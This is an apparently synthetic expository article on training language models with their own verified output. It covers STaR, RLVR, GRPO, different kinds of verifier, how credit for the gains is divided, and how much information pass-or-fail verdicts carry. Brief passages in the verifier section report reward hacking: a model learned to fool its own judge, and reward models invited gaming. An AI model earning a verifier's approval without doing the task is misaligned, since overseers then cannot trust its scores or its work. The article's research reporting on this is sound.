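# External verifiers and model judgment as sources of improvement in AI training on synthetic data

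## How a model is trained on its own verified output

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to make example texts more likely. For years, people wrote nearly all of these examples. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, often the same one they are training.

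Training a model on everything it writes would mostly reinforce what it already does, including its errors, so developers check the output first. The model that produces candidate answers is the generator, and whatever accepts or rejects them is the verifier. An external verifier checks answers by computation or measurement, without relying on any model's judgment. For example, a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output. A model judge is a language model, either the generator or another model, that reads and evaluates the answer. A verified loop repeatedly trains a model on output that an external verifier has filtered or scored. A self-judged loop instead uses a model judge or agreement among the model's own answers. Both kinds of loop can make models better at their tasks, but researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the check and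 how much comes from abilities the model already had.

### One round

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early version of the loop for language models. They had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop at Google DeepMind with larger models, on competition mathematics and introductory programming exercises.

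A developer starts each round by choosing tasks whose answers can be checked. Suppose the developer has 1,000 programming problems, each with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The generator makes 8 attempts at each problem, and the attempts differ because it draws its text at random from its probabilities. The developer runs the tests on all 8,000 programs. If one in eight passes, 1,000 programs pass and 7,000 fail. The developer updates the model with these results, and the updated model becomes the generator for the next round.

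The one-in-eight average doesn't show how the passes are spread over the problems, which matters a good deal. If every problem had the same one-in-eight chance per attempt, all 8 attempts would fail with probability $(7/8)^8 \approx 0.34$, so about 344 problems would end the round with no passing program and about 656 with at least one. At the other extreme, the generator would solve 125 problems every time and the other 875 never. It would still produce 1,000 passing programs, but all of them would be for problems the model could already solve. The usual measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is 12.5% in both cases, but pass@8 is about 66% in the even case and 12.5% in the uneven one.

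Real loops fall somewhere between, but lean towards the easy problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that making the same number of attempts at every problem fills the accepted set with problems that have high acceptance rates. To counter this, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 correct answers per problem, from 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each programming problem.

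On the mathematics problems, Singh and colleagues found that repeating the round improved the model slightly more than drawing more solutions in a single round. One round with three times as many solutions per problem brought the model to 40.3% on the test set, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds lowered the test scores, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

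Each round of training can start from the original model instead of the improved one. Zelikman's group and Singh's both retrained the original model on the newest answers in each round, so improvements carried over only through the data. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop on small programs in which each generator learns only from the programs accepted in that round, on fresh tasks, partly to make any collapse visible.

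### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The simpler of the two common updates discards the failures and trains the model on the rest, exactly as if people had written them. For each problem $x$ and accepted answer $a$ in the kept set $D$, the developer adjusts the model $\pi$ to raise

$$\sum_{(x,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid x),$$

the log-probability that the model would produce the accepted answers. The literature has several names for this, among them rejection sampling fine-tuning and RAFT. In the running example the 1,000 passing programs become training text and the 7,000 failures leave no trace. The verifier's whole contribution is the choice of which programs to keep, and every line of the text is the generator's.

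A problem that the generator never solves adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stalled for this reason, so they showed the model the right answer, asked it for reasoning that leads there, and then trained it on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. This often raised accuracy. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, so they did not use it.

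The method is still used at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 training samples that way.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The other common update, reinforcement learning, also uses the failures. It adjusts the model according to a numerical reward for each output. Before 2024, developers mostly took that reward from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the same procedure with a verification function in place of the reward model. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (February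 2026) described RLVR as a dominant paradigm.

The update makes accepted answers likelier and rejected ones less likely. How hard it pushes depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek used one by the name of GRPO, which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

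where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. Take a problem from the running example where one program of the eight passes, and give a pass 1 point and a failure 0. The passing program scores about +2.65 and each failing one about −0.38. With four passes out of eight the scores would be +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a much stronger push than a routine one. And if all eight fail, or all eight pass, no attempt differs from the average and the group teaches the model nothing. In the even version of the example that happens to about a third of the problems. Some developers drop such problems outright: *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an algorithm, DAPO, that filters out any problem without a single successful attempt.

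DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in the series, for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. It received a reward for correctness, which was checked against a known answer or, for programs, with a compiler and a set of test cases. It received a further reward for putting the answer in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

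Training on failed answers as well as accepted ones barely improves average accuracy. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in several ways and averaged the results over three benchmarks. The untrained model scored 23.6%. Fine-tuning on accepted answers raised the score to 52.3%, a refined version of that method to 56.1%, and GRPO, which also uses the failures, to 56.3%.

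The failures matter more to the variety of the model's output. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two parts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, and trained with each alone, using 8 attempts per problem. On the same mathematics model, rewarding only correct answers improved single-attempt accuracy, but the trained model did worse than the original when both were allowed more than 8 attempts. Penalising only wrong answers produced a model that matched or beat the original at every number of attempts up to 256. Xiong and colleagues also saw variety shrink quickly when they trained on accepted answers alone, but found that problems on which every attempt was wrong could do real harm in some versions of the update. A failure may be most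 useful alongside a success on the same problem, though neither experiment isolates that effect.

### What does the verifying

These steps are the same for every kind of verifier. The table orders verifiers by how much their verdicts rely on a model's judgment, from not at all to entirely. The order reflects only the verdict, because a model may have written the tests used to reach it.

| Verifier | What it tests | What it misses |
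|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof follows by the rules of the logic | Whether the formal statement is the theorem that anyone had in mind |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right output on the chosen inputs | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Simulator | Whether a design or action works in a computed imitation of part of the world | Anything that the imitation omits or gets wrong |
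| Physical experiment | Whether the thing works under the conditions of the trial | Other conditions, slow effects, faults in the measurement |
| Human grader | Whether the answer satisfies a person who examines it | Errors beyond the grader's time or expertise |
| Trained reward model | Whether the answer resembles those with good labels in the reward model's training data | Faults that the labels never marked, and answers unlike any in that data |
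| Model judge | Whether a language model, on reading the answer, rules it correct | Errors that the judge would make too, and wording that sways it |
| Majority vote | Whether the answer matches the generator's own most frequent answer | Any mistake that the generator makes consistently |

Strictly speaking, the top four rows tie, because none of them relies on a model's judgment. They are ordered by how conclusive each check is. A proof checker leaves almost no doubt about whether a proof is valid, while experimental results are noisy. Human graders are a borderline case because they use judgment, though not a model's.

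Even a check that doesn't rely on model judgment may cover only part of the task. *Teacher-Free Self-Training* addresses this by splitting each task's examples into a visible set and a held-out set. The system keeps only candidate programs that pass the visible examples, and the held-out examples then test whether the selected program works more generally.

Mathematics loops mostly use a cruder external verifier, which compares the final answer with a key. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by guesswork, while bad reasoning can produce the right number. They read the reasoning by hand for the hardest school-level problems that their models had solved, those with a success rate under 5%. The original model had at least one sound derivation for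 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR-trained model for 23 of 25. Most of these problems were therefore solved soundly at least once, but other correct answers to the same problems may have been flukes, and a loop that trains on accepted answers would train on those as well.

The reliability of a trained reward model depends largely on where its labels came from. *V-STaR* (2024) samples many solutions to each problem, labels each as correct or incorrect, and trains a model to predict the label. Even if the labels are sound, the model can only estimate whether a new answer is correct. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another DeepSeek model had decided which answer in each pair was better, so both the labels and the resulting scores were model judgments. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that they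 invite reward hacking, which means earning the verifier's approval without doing the task. *Tulu 3* likewise reports better results from the verifiable reward alone than from adding a reward model's score to it.

Model judges can also be fooled, and whether they are can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a model judged its own solutions to a number puzzle under four sets of instructions. Under three of them, the model learned to produce answers that fooled the judge. Under the most explicit set, it improved about as much as it did with a formal checker, roughly 20% over the baseline.

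Developers can make a judge more reliable in several ways. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked the judge about each answer many times and discarded the answers on which its verdicts were split. Developers can also give the judge a reference solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) builds on the observation that a model that cannot reliably criticise an attempt from scratch can find the gaps when it is given the solution. A judge with a reference solution belongs a row or so higher in the table than a judge without one.

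Majority voting needs no second model or answer key. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the standard rewards, as a higher score for answers on which several lines of reasoning agree. But if only one of 8 attempts at a mathematics problem is right, any two attempts that reach the same wrong answer outvote it. Voting helps when the generator produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but on harder problems it can reward errors.

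### Credit and rules

Two questions about these loops are easy to confuse. The credit question is who or what deserves credit when a loop improves a model: the verifier, the generator, or the people who chose the tasks and built the checks. The rule question is how laws, treaties and company policies should treat the loop, given that some rules on using AI to improve AI exist and others have been proposed.

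People connect the two because a rule about AI improving AI seems to require that the improvement come from an AI. If it came from the outside world, through tests that ran or experiments that worked, the training may not count as AI improving AI.

Knowing whether the verifier or the generator produced the gain doesn't settle whether the training loop should be regulated. Someone could attribute the entire gain from those 8,000 programs to the unit tests and still want the loop regulated because of what the resulting model can do. Someone else could attribute all of the improvement to the generator and see no reason to regulate a model that has only got better at integrals.

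## Three views of where the improvement comes from

In the running example, the generator wrote all 1,000 accepted programs, and the unit tests selected them from 8,000. Some researchers credit the improvement to the tests, or more broadly to external verifiers. Others credit the model, since it could evidently write those programs before it was trained on them. One can also argue that the credit should not be divided.

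### The environment supplies the gain

Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University study automated planning, in which a computer works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that large language models (LLMs) are bad at planning but good at guessing plans, and proposed pairing them with programs that check the guesses. In LLM-Modulo, the model reads the problem and proposes a plan, which several checkers then examine. One might test whether each action is possible when its turn comes, and another whether the plan keeps to a budget. If any checker finds a fault, a controller puts the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. A language model may judge style, but the system accepts a plan only when every correctness checker has approved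 it.

The checkers make this system sound, meaning that any plan it returns is correct according to the task description they use. How often it finds a plan depends on the model's guesses. On Blocks World, a family of puzzles about restacking blocks, the loop solved 82% of the puzzles within 15 rounds, while none of the six models in the group's comparison solved more than 60% alone. Language models made poor checkers. When GPT-4 criticised its own attempts to colour the nodes of a network so that no two neighbours matched, it did worse than with its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings. The group concluded that models can't improve by training on plans they have criticised themselves.

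That conclusion was too broad. In the later experiment by Simonds and colleagues, a carefully instructed model judge did about as well as a formal checker. Models also became much better at planning. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 solved 97% of 600 Blocks World problems without a checker, compared with 35.5% for the older GPT-4o. On a version that disguises the names of the objects and actions, R1 solved 42.6% and GPT-4o none.

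They argue that training can "partially compile the verification signal into generation". After enough rounds of training on the verifier's selections, the model needs fewer attempts, and for some problems it no longer needs the verifier. They describe what others call self-improvement as "incrementally compiling the verifier signal into the base LLM".

Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that the text a model writes before its answer is reasoning. They examined models trained to imitate the step-by-step records of search algorithms, and found that a significant fraction of the records the models produced broke the algorithm's rules, sometimes on the way to a correct answer. This claim is still in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) called the science "far from settled", two months after a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved a famous open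 problem in mathematics in one shot. The compiling account doesn't depend on the claim, because a verifier could have taught a model either to reason or to retrieve answers.

David Silver and Richard Sutton also attribute the improvement to the environment, but for a different reason. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to training on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. For example, a baker who calls a cake recipe good after only reading it is prejudging. Silver and Sutton count a report from someone who has eaten the cake as a grounded reward, even though it comes from a person.

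They argue that raters can't reward a strategy if they don't recognize its merit, so a model trained on their ratings stops improving somewhere near the limits of human understanding. They imagine an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits. Only interaction with the world could have corrected it. Without such interaction, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their leading example of learning through interaction is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind theorem prover that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system.

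Verified loops do not fit neatly into this distinction. Silver and Sutton cite STaR, an early loop by Zelikman and colleagues, as a case of fitting a model's reasoning to answers that human experts had determined. By that standard, much RLVR on mathematics problems with answer keys is still learning from people. AlphaProof's proof system applies the rules of a logic and does not use observations of the world. "The environment" therefore includes a person eating cake, a carbon dioxide sensor and a piece of software, which have in common only that nobody's advance opinion of the answer decides the reward. The essay also reports no experiment that separates the environment's contribution from the learner's, so it supports a claim about how far improvement can go better than a claim about what produced it.

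### The model supplies the gain

The opposing view addresses why models often improve when they train on their own output without outside feedback, even though this adds no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes the improvement to "hidden knowledge", an ability the model already has but that ordinary use doesn't reliably bring out. Training makes that ability easy to reach, a process the paper calls sharpening.

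Choosing the most likely next fragment at each step can miss a model's most likely complete answer. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer has a 6% chance. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a 36% chance. A program that always takes the most likely next fragment will choose A and end up with a 6% answer. The most likely complete answer, which begins with B, is easy to score once someone has written it out, but it is hard to find among all possible texts. In the worst case, no known method finds it efficiently.

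Formally, let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r_{\text{self}}$ be a score that the model itself can compute for any answer. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives, nearly always, the answer with the best score:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

In the simplest version the score is the log-probability, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, so sharpening makes the 36% answer in the example nearly certain. This helps only if a model's more probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues found that they often are. Across seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Some of the models were then trained on answers chosen this way, and they kept much of the benefit in ordinary use.

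They also worked out what sharpening costs. If $y^\star(x)$ is the best-scoring answer, the price depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of draws before the best answer first turns up. For the 36% answer that is about 3 draws. For a one-in-a-million answer it is a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and scores them needs a number of draws that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid that cost, if the family of models has a helpful structure.

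All of this concerns training without external feedback, so applying it to a verified loop is an extension. It is a natural one, though. Replace the model's own score with a verdict $r$ that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and use a penalty of strength $\beta$ to keep the trained model close to the original. The best possible result of the training is then

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

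Training makes every accepted answer more likely relative to every rejected one by the same factor, which is about 148 when $\beta = 0.2$. If the model solved a problem one time in eight before training, it now solves it about 95% of the time. A one-in-a-million success rate rises to about 0.015%, and an answer the model could never give stays at zero. The accepted answers keep their old proportions relative to one another. On this arithmetic, the verifier adds no new solutions, and training only makes the model more likely to give the correct ones it could already produce.

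However, the formula overstates the model's contribution. It treats each problem separately, while real training adjusts parameters that all problems share, so success on easy problems may raise the odds of success on hard ones. The formula would also work just as well with the verdicts reversed, in which case wrong answers would become common. The model could already produce both right and wrong answers, so something else had to determine which kind to amplify.

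### The gain is a joint product

Even Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the model is necessary, since a verifier can only select from what the model proposes. In their earlier work, LLM-Modulo reached only about 10% on the disguised version of Blocks World because the models rarely came up with a plausible plan, even though the checker was as reliable as ever.

The dependence is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the fraction of the generator's answers that are correct, $a$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Filtering raises the fraction of correct answers by

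$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the generator and is zero if the generator is always wrong or always right. The factor $a-b$ depends on the verifier and is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If either factor is zero, filtering doesn't change the fraction of correct answers. In the running example, perfect tests raise the fraction of correct programs from 12.5% to 100%. If the tests also let through a tenth of the wrong programs, the accepted set grows to 1,700 and only 59% of it is correct. These percentages measure the quality of the training data, not what the model learns from it, though a model is unlikely to benefit from filtering that leaves the fraction of correct answers unchanged.

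The generator and the verifier guard against different failures. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a generator proposes a solution step by step and a verifier accepts or rejects each step. The procedure can fail to find a solution because the generator is too weak, because the attempts run out, or because the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects a step. But it returns a wrong solution only if the verifier accepts a wrong step. Someone who cares mainly about errors will therefore give the verifier more credit than someone who cares mainly about how many problems get solved, and both views are consistent with the mathematics.

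Dividing credit for the improvement into percentages requires an accounting convention. Suppose the unit tests wrongly reject half of the 1,000 correct programs, so that only 500 get through. Doubling the generator's success rate would raise that number to 1,000, and so would repairing the tests. Doing both would raise it to 2,000, a gain of 1,500, and whichever change comes second appears to contribute 1,000 of that. Averaging the two orders credits each change with 750, but nothing in the training loop corresponds to that split.

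Arguments about nature and nurture ran into this problem long ago. BlueSci's *You Are Your Genes and Your Environment* credits the psychologist Donald Hebb with the usual illustration, asking whether the length or the width of a rectangle contributes more to its area. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He argues that counting bricks is a fair way to measure the work of two men who both lay them, but if one man lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of brick with the volume of mortar. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, no quantities belong to them separately.

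Geneticists had tried to get round this problem by dividing up the differences between individuals instead. This is legitimate, and it works for rectangles too. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability* notes that a group of rectangles can differ in area mainly because they differ in length. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which group one looks at. If every laboratory used the same test suite, for example, differences between their models would seem to owe nothing to tests. He recommended a full table of the outcome for each combination of causes, unless a change in one cause has the same effect whatever the other is. Separate contributions mean something beyond the group studied only in that exceptional case. Lewontin thought such tables were impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. AI developers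 are better placed because they can train the same generator with several verifiers.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go without studying human games. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search guided by the network uses the rules of the game to try out continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the final result. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

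Silver was a lead author of this work, which is the clearest success for the environment view. The network began with random parameters, so everything it learned about good play came from games in which the rules determined the legal moves and the results. Silver and Sutton stress that it found strategies new to human players.

That leaves little room for latent ability in the starting network. A defender of the sharpening account can point instead to the search, which finds good moves slowly, while training teaches the network to find them at once. Huang and colleagues similarly describe training that saves a model from having to draw 50 answers each time. One could also argue that AlphaZero only computed what followed from the rules of chess, since they already determine the result of every position under perfect play. But the ability would then be latent in the rules rather than in the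 model, so this argument doesn't support crediting the model with the improvement.

With AlphaZero, too, the source of the improvement depends on what is being compared. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the 2017 paper on the program, reports that it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. *Learning to Play* (2026) nevertheless shows AlphaZero with the higher rating. Both programs play by the same rules, so the difference must come from AlphaZero's network and its search. Between AlphaZero's chess and Go networks, however, the architecture is the same, and what the two networks learned differs because the rules do.

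Language models don't train under such good conditions. A player that faces itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it can both win and lose at every stage, whereas a model that fails all 8 attempts at a programming problem learns nothing from them. The rules of chess also define the whole task, while unit tests check only some of what a program should do. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents of this kind never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones.

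### Where the views differ on facts

The three views differ partly over how to use the word "credit", which no experiment will settle. They also differ over information, whether one part can replace another, and how far training can move a model from where it started.

The dispute about information is over how much a model can learn from verdicts. An external verdict gives the model information it lacked, but a pass or a failure contains very little compared with the text of a whole program. If a model has learned more than its verdicts could convey, the rest must have come from elsewhere, most plausibly from what it had already learned.

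Replacing the verifier or the generator is a more direct way to test where the improvement comes from. If a model judge produced the same gain as a test suite, it would be hard to credit the gain to the tests' independence of any model. If a much weaker generator gained just as much from the same tests, latent ability would seem unimportant. On the joint-product view, neither result should hold in general, because how much a better verifier helps should depend on the generator it is paired with.

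Silver and Sutton's view depends most on whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve. If the environment can teach something new, the trained model should solve problems that the original would not solve in any practical number of attempts, whereas if training only sharpens existing abilities, the original should match the trained model given enough attempts. AlphaZero got far beyond its random starting point. Researchers have used pass@k to test whether language models also improve in this way, and they disagree about the results.

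## How much information a pass-or-fail verdict carries

In the running example, the generator writes 8,000 programs and the unit tests return 8,000 verdicts. In information theory, both are measured in bits, which sets an upper limit on what the model can learn from the verdicts. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten such answers can identify one item among 1,024.

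### Counting the bits

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes program $y$, and let $p$ be the chance that an attempt passes. Discarding the failures leaves the passing programs in their old proportions, but their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of $1/p$:

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{p} \quad \text{for every passing } y.$$

The usual measure of how far the new probabilities $q$ have moved from the old ones is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of their ratio over the accepted programs:

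$$D(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

The ratio is $1/p$ for every passing program, so its average logarithm is $\log_2(1/p)$. With $p = 1/8$, selection adds 3 bits to each kept program, or about 3,000 bits for all 1,000.

The verdicts contain somewhat more, because failures are informative too. A pass carries 3 bits, while a failure, the expected outcome, carries only $\log_2(8/7) \approx 0.19$. On average a verdict carries at most 0.544 bits, or about 4,350 bits for all 8,000. Fine-tuning on the accepted programs alone does not use the 1,350 bits in the failures. Verifier mistakes would lower these totals.

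How the passes are spread over the problems also matters. In the uneven case, where the generator always solves 125 problems and never solves the other 875, a kept program still carries 3 bits, but all three concern which problem it belongs to, and none separates a good program from a bad one for the same problem. The first verdict on a problem also determines the other seven, so together the verdicts carry only about 540 bits.

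The kept programs are far longer than the verdicts. Suppose each program has 300 tokens, the fragments in which a model writes, from a vocabulary of 100,000. Specifying one from scratch takes about 5,000 bits. The generator assigns some continuations much higher probabilities than others, and if that reduces the average to one bit per token, anyone who has the generator can specify the program in 300 bits. Selection by the tests reduces this to 297. On these assumed figures, the generator's probabilities account for 4,700 bits of the reduction and the tests for 3. Much of the 4,700 covers routine matters such as the grammar of the programming language, but a program can't pass without them, and the generator proposed every token.

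### When passes become rare

A rare success is more informative than a common one. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the two ways of training, reports the researcher Rishabh Agarwal's argument that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The formula supports this, giving about 20 bits for the first and 3.3 bits for the second. But rare successes also appear less often in the data. The table shows the expected totals for 8,000 attempts when every attempt has the same chance of passing.

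| Chance of passing | Programs kept | Bits per kept program | Bits added by selection | Bits in all the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1/8 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 4,350 |
| 1/1,000 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 91 |
| 1/1,000,000 | usually none | 20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0 | none | undefined | 0 | 0 |

When the model has no chance of solving a problem ($p = 0$), every attempt fails, so the verdicts carry no information and there is no accepted program to train on. More attempts don't help, although training on other problems might raise $p$ above zero.

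Training becomes inefficient well before that point. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on mathematics problems with GRPO, using groups of four attempts at the same problem. Early in training, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B got about 3% of its attempts right. In 90% of its groups, all four attempts received the same verdict, so the model learned nothing from them. DeepSeek-7B got about 1% right, and 97% of its groups received identical verdicts.

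### How little a model needs to store

Real training runs supply more verdicts, but the total information remains small. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit per attempt, the most a pass-or-fail verdict can carry. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so its verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the capacity of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at roughly 30 trillion bits, or about 3 bits per token of its training text. These are rough figures for different models, but they differ by a factor of several million.

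If verdicts supply so little information, a model should need few parameters to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's parameters and trains small matrices added to them. On mathematics problems, the smallest version, with 3 million trained parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion parameters of a Llama model.

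Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters, and changed each of its weight matrices only by adding

$$U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. The experiment used GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, with three passes through the set and four attempts per problem, and rewarded only exact answers.

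Training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen two-byte numbers contain 208 bits, so training could produce at most $2^{208}$ variants of the model, all determined in advance by the original weights and the random matrices. The 90,000 verdicts could have carried up to 90,000 bits, nearly all of them unnecessary.

The size of the gain is less certain. Another table in the paper gives the untrained score on the same problems as 88.2%, a figure measured by a different group, which would leave only a few points to gain. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3%, also measured by that group, to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

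Training on written solutions needed far more trainable parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and only 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitating a solution gives the model no signal about which details matter, so it ends up storing them all, whereas across many rewarded and unrewarded attempts, only the relevant details consistently coincide with reward. The solutions came with the dataset, though, so this comparison doesn't cover fine-tuning on a model's own accepted answers.

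The result also depends heavily on the original model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues think Qwen may have seen similar problems in its earlier training. They theorize that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics.

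The later experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they are not an exact repeat because they shared the trained numbers between matrices differently. With four parameters, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer. Passes were so scarce for those three models that most groups gave no signal, but this may not explain their small gains, because a search that uses every verdict did no better. Llama and Mistral improved by about 19 points on GSM8K when the researchers trained tens of millions of parameters, so these two models could learn from verdicts but needed changes to more parameters.

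That search is perhaps the clearest case of a large gain from little information. It tries values for the few trained parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and uses the counts so far to choose the next values. Each count carries at most 8 bits, and a typical run used about 500 of them, so the search received no more than about 4,000 bits. With four trained parameters, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 10.3 points.

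Changes inside the models are also consistent with this. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) traced which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, became active during training. Training models to imitate written reasoning activated many new heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated heads but later dropped many of them, ending with a small set. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of what the model already has.

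### What the count leaves out

The verdicts carry only a small part of the information that people put into the training loop. Somebody chose 1,000 problems worth solving, wrote them down, and worked out what a correct program should do. Tests for a tax calculator, for example, contain the tax rates, and a generator that hasn't learned them can find them only by guessing and seeing which programs pass. A single verdict reveals very little of what is in the tests. The researcher Susan Zhang points out in *sft v rl* that this is the developer's choice, since scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result would give the model more information per attempt.

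The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, observes that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, even though it supplies so little information. The post's explanation is that predicting every token of a text yields many bits, most of them irrelevant to the task, while a reward concerns only success. The post adds that this works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. A model that had to learn language from pass-or-fail verdicts would need far more bits than they could supply.

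### Verifiers that compute and verifiers that measure

All these figures apply to verdicts that the model can't predict. Whether anyone could predict them depends on the verifier. A proof checker's verdict follows from the text of the proof and the rules of the logic, so a person with enough time could work it out on paper without gathering any facts about the world. The verdict therefore carries no information for an observer with unlimited time.

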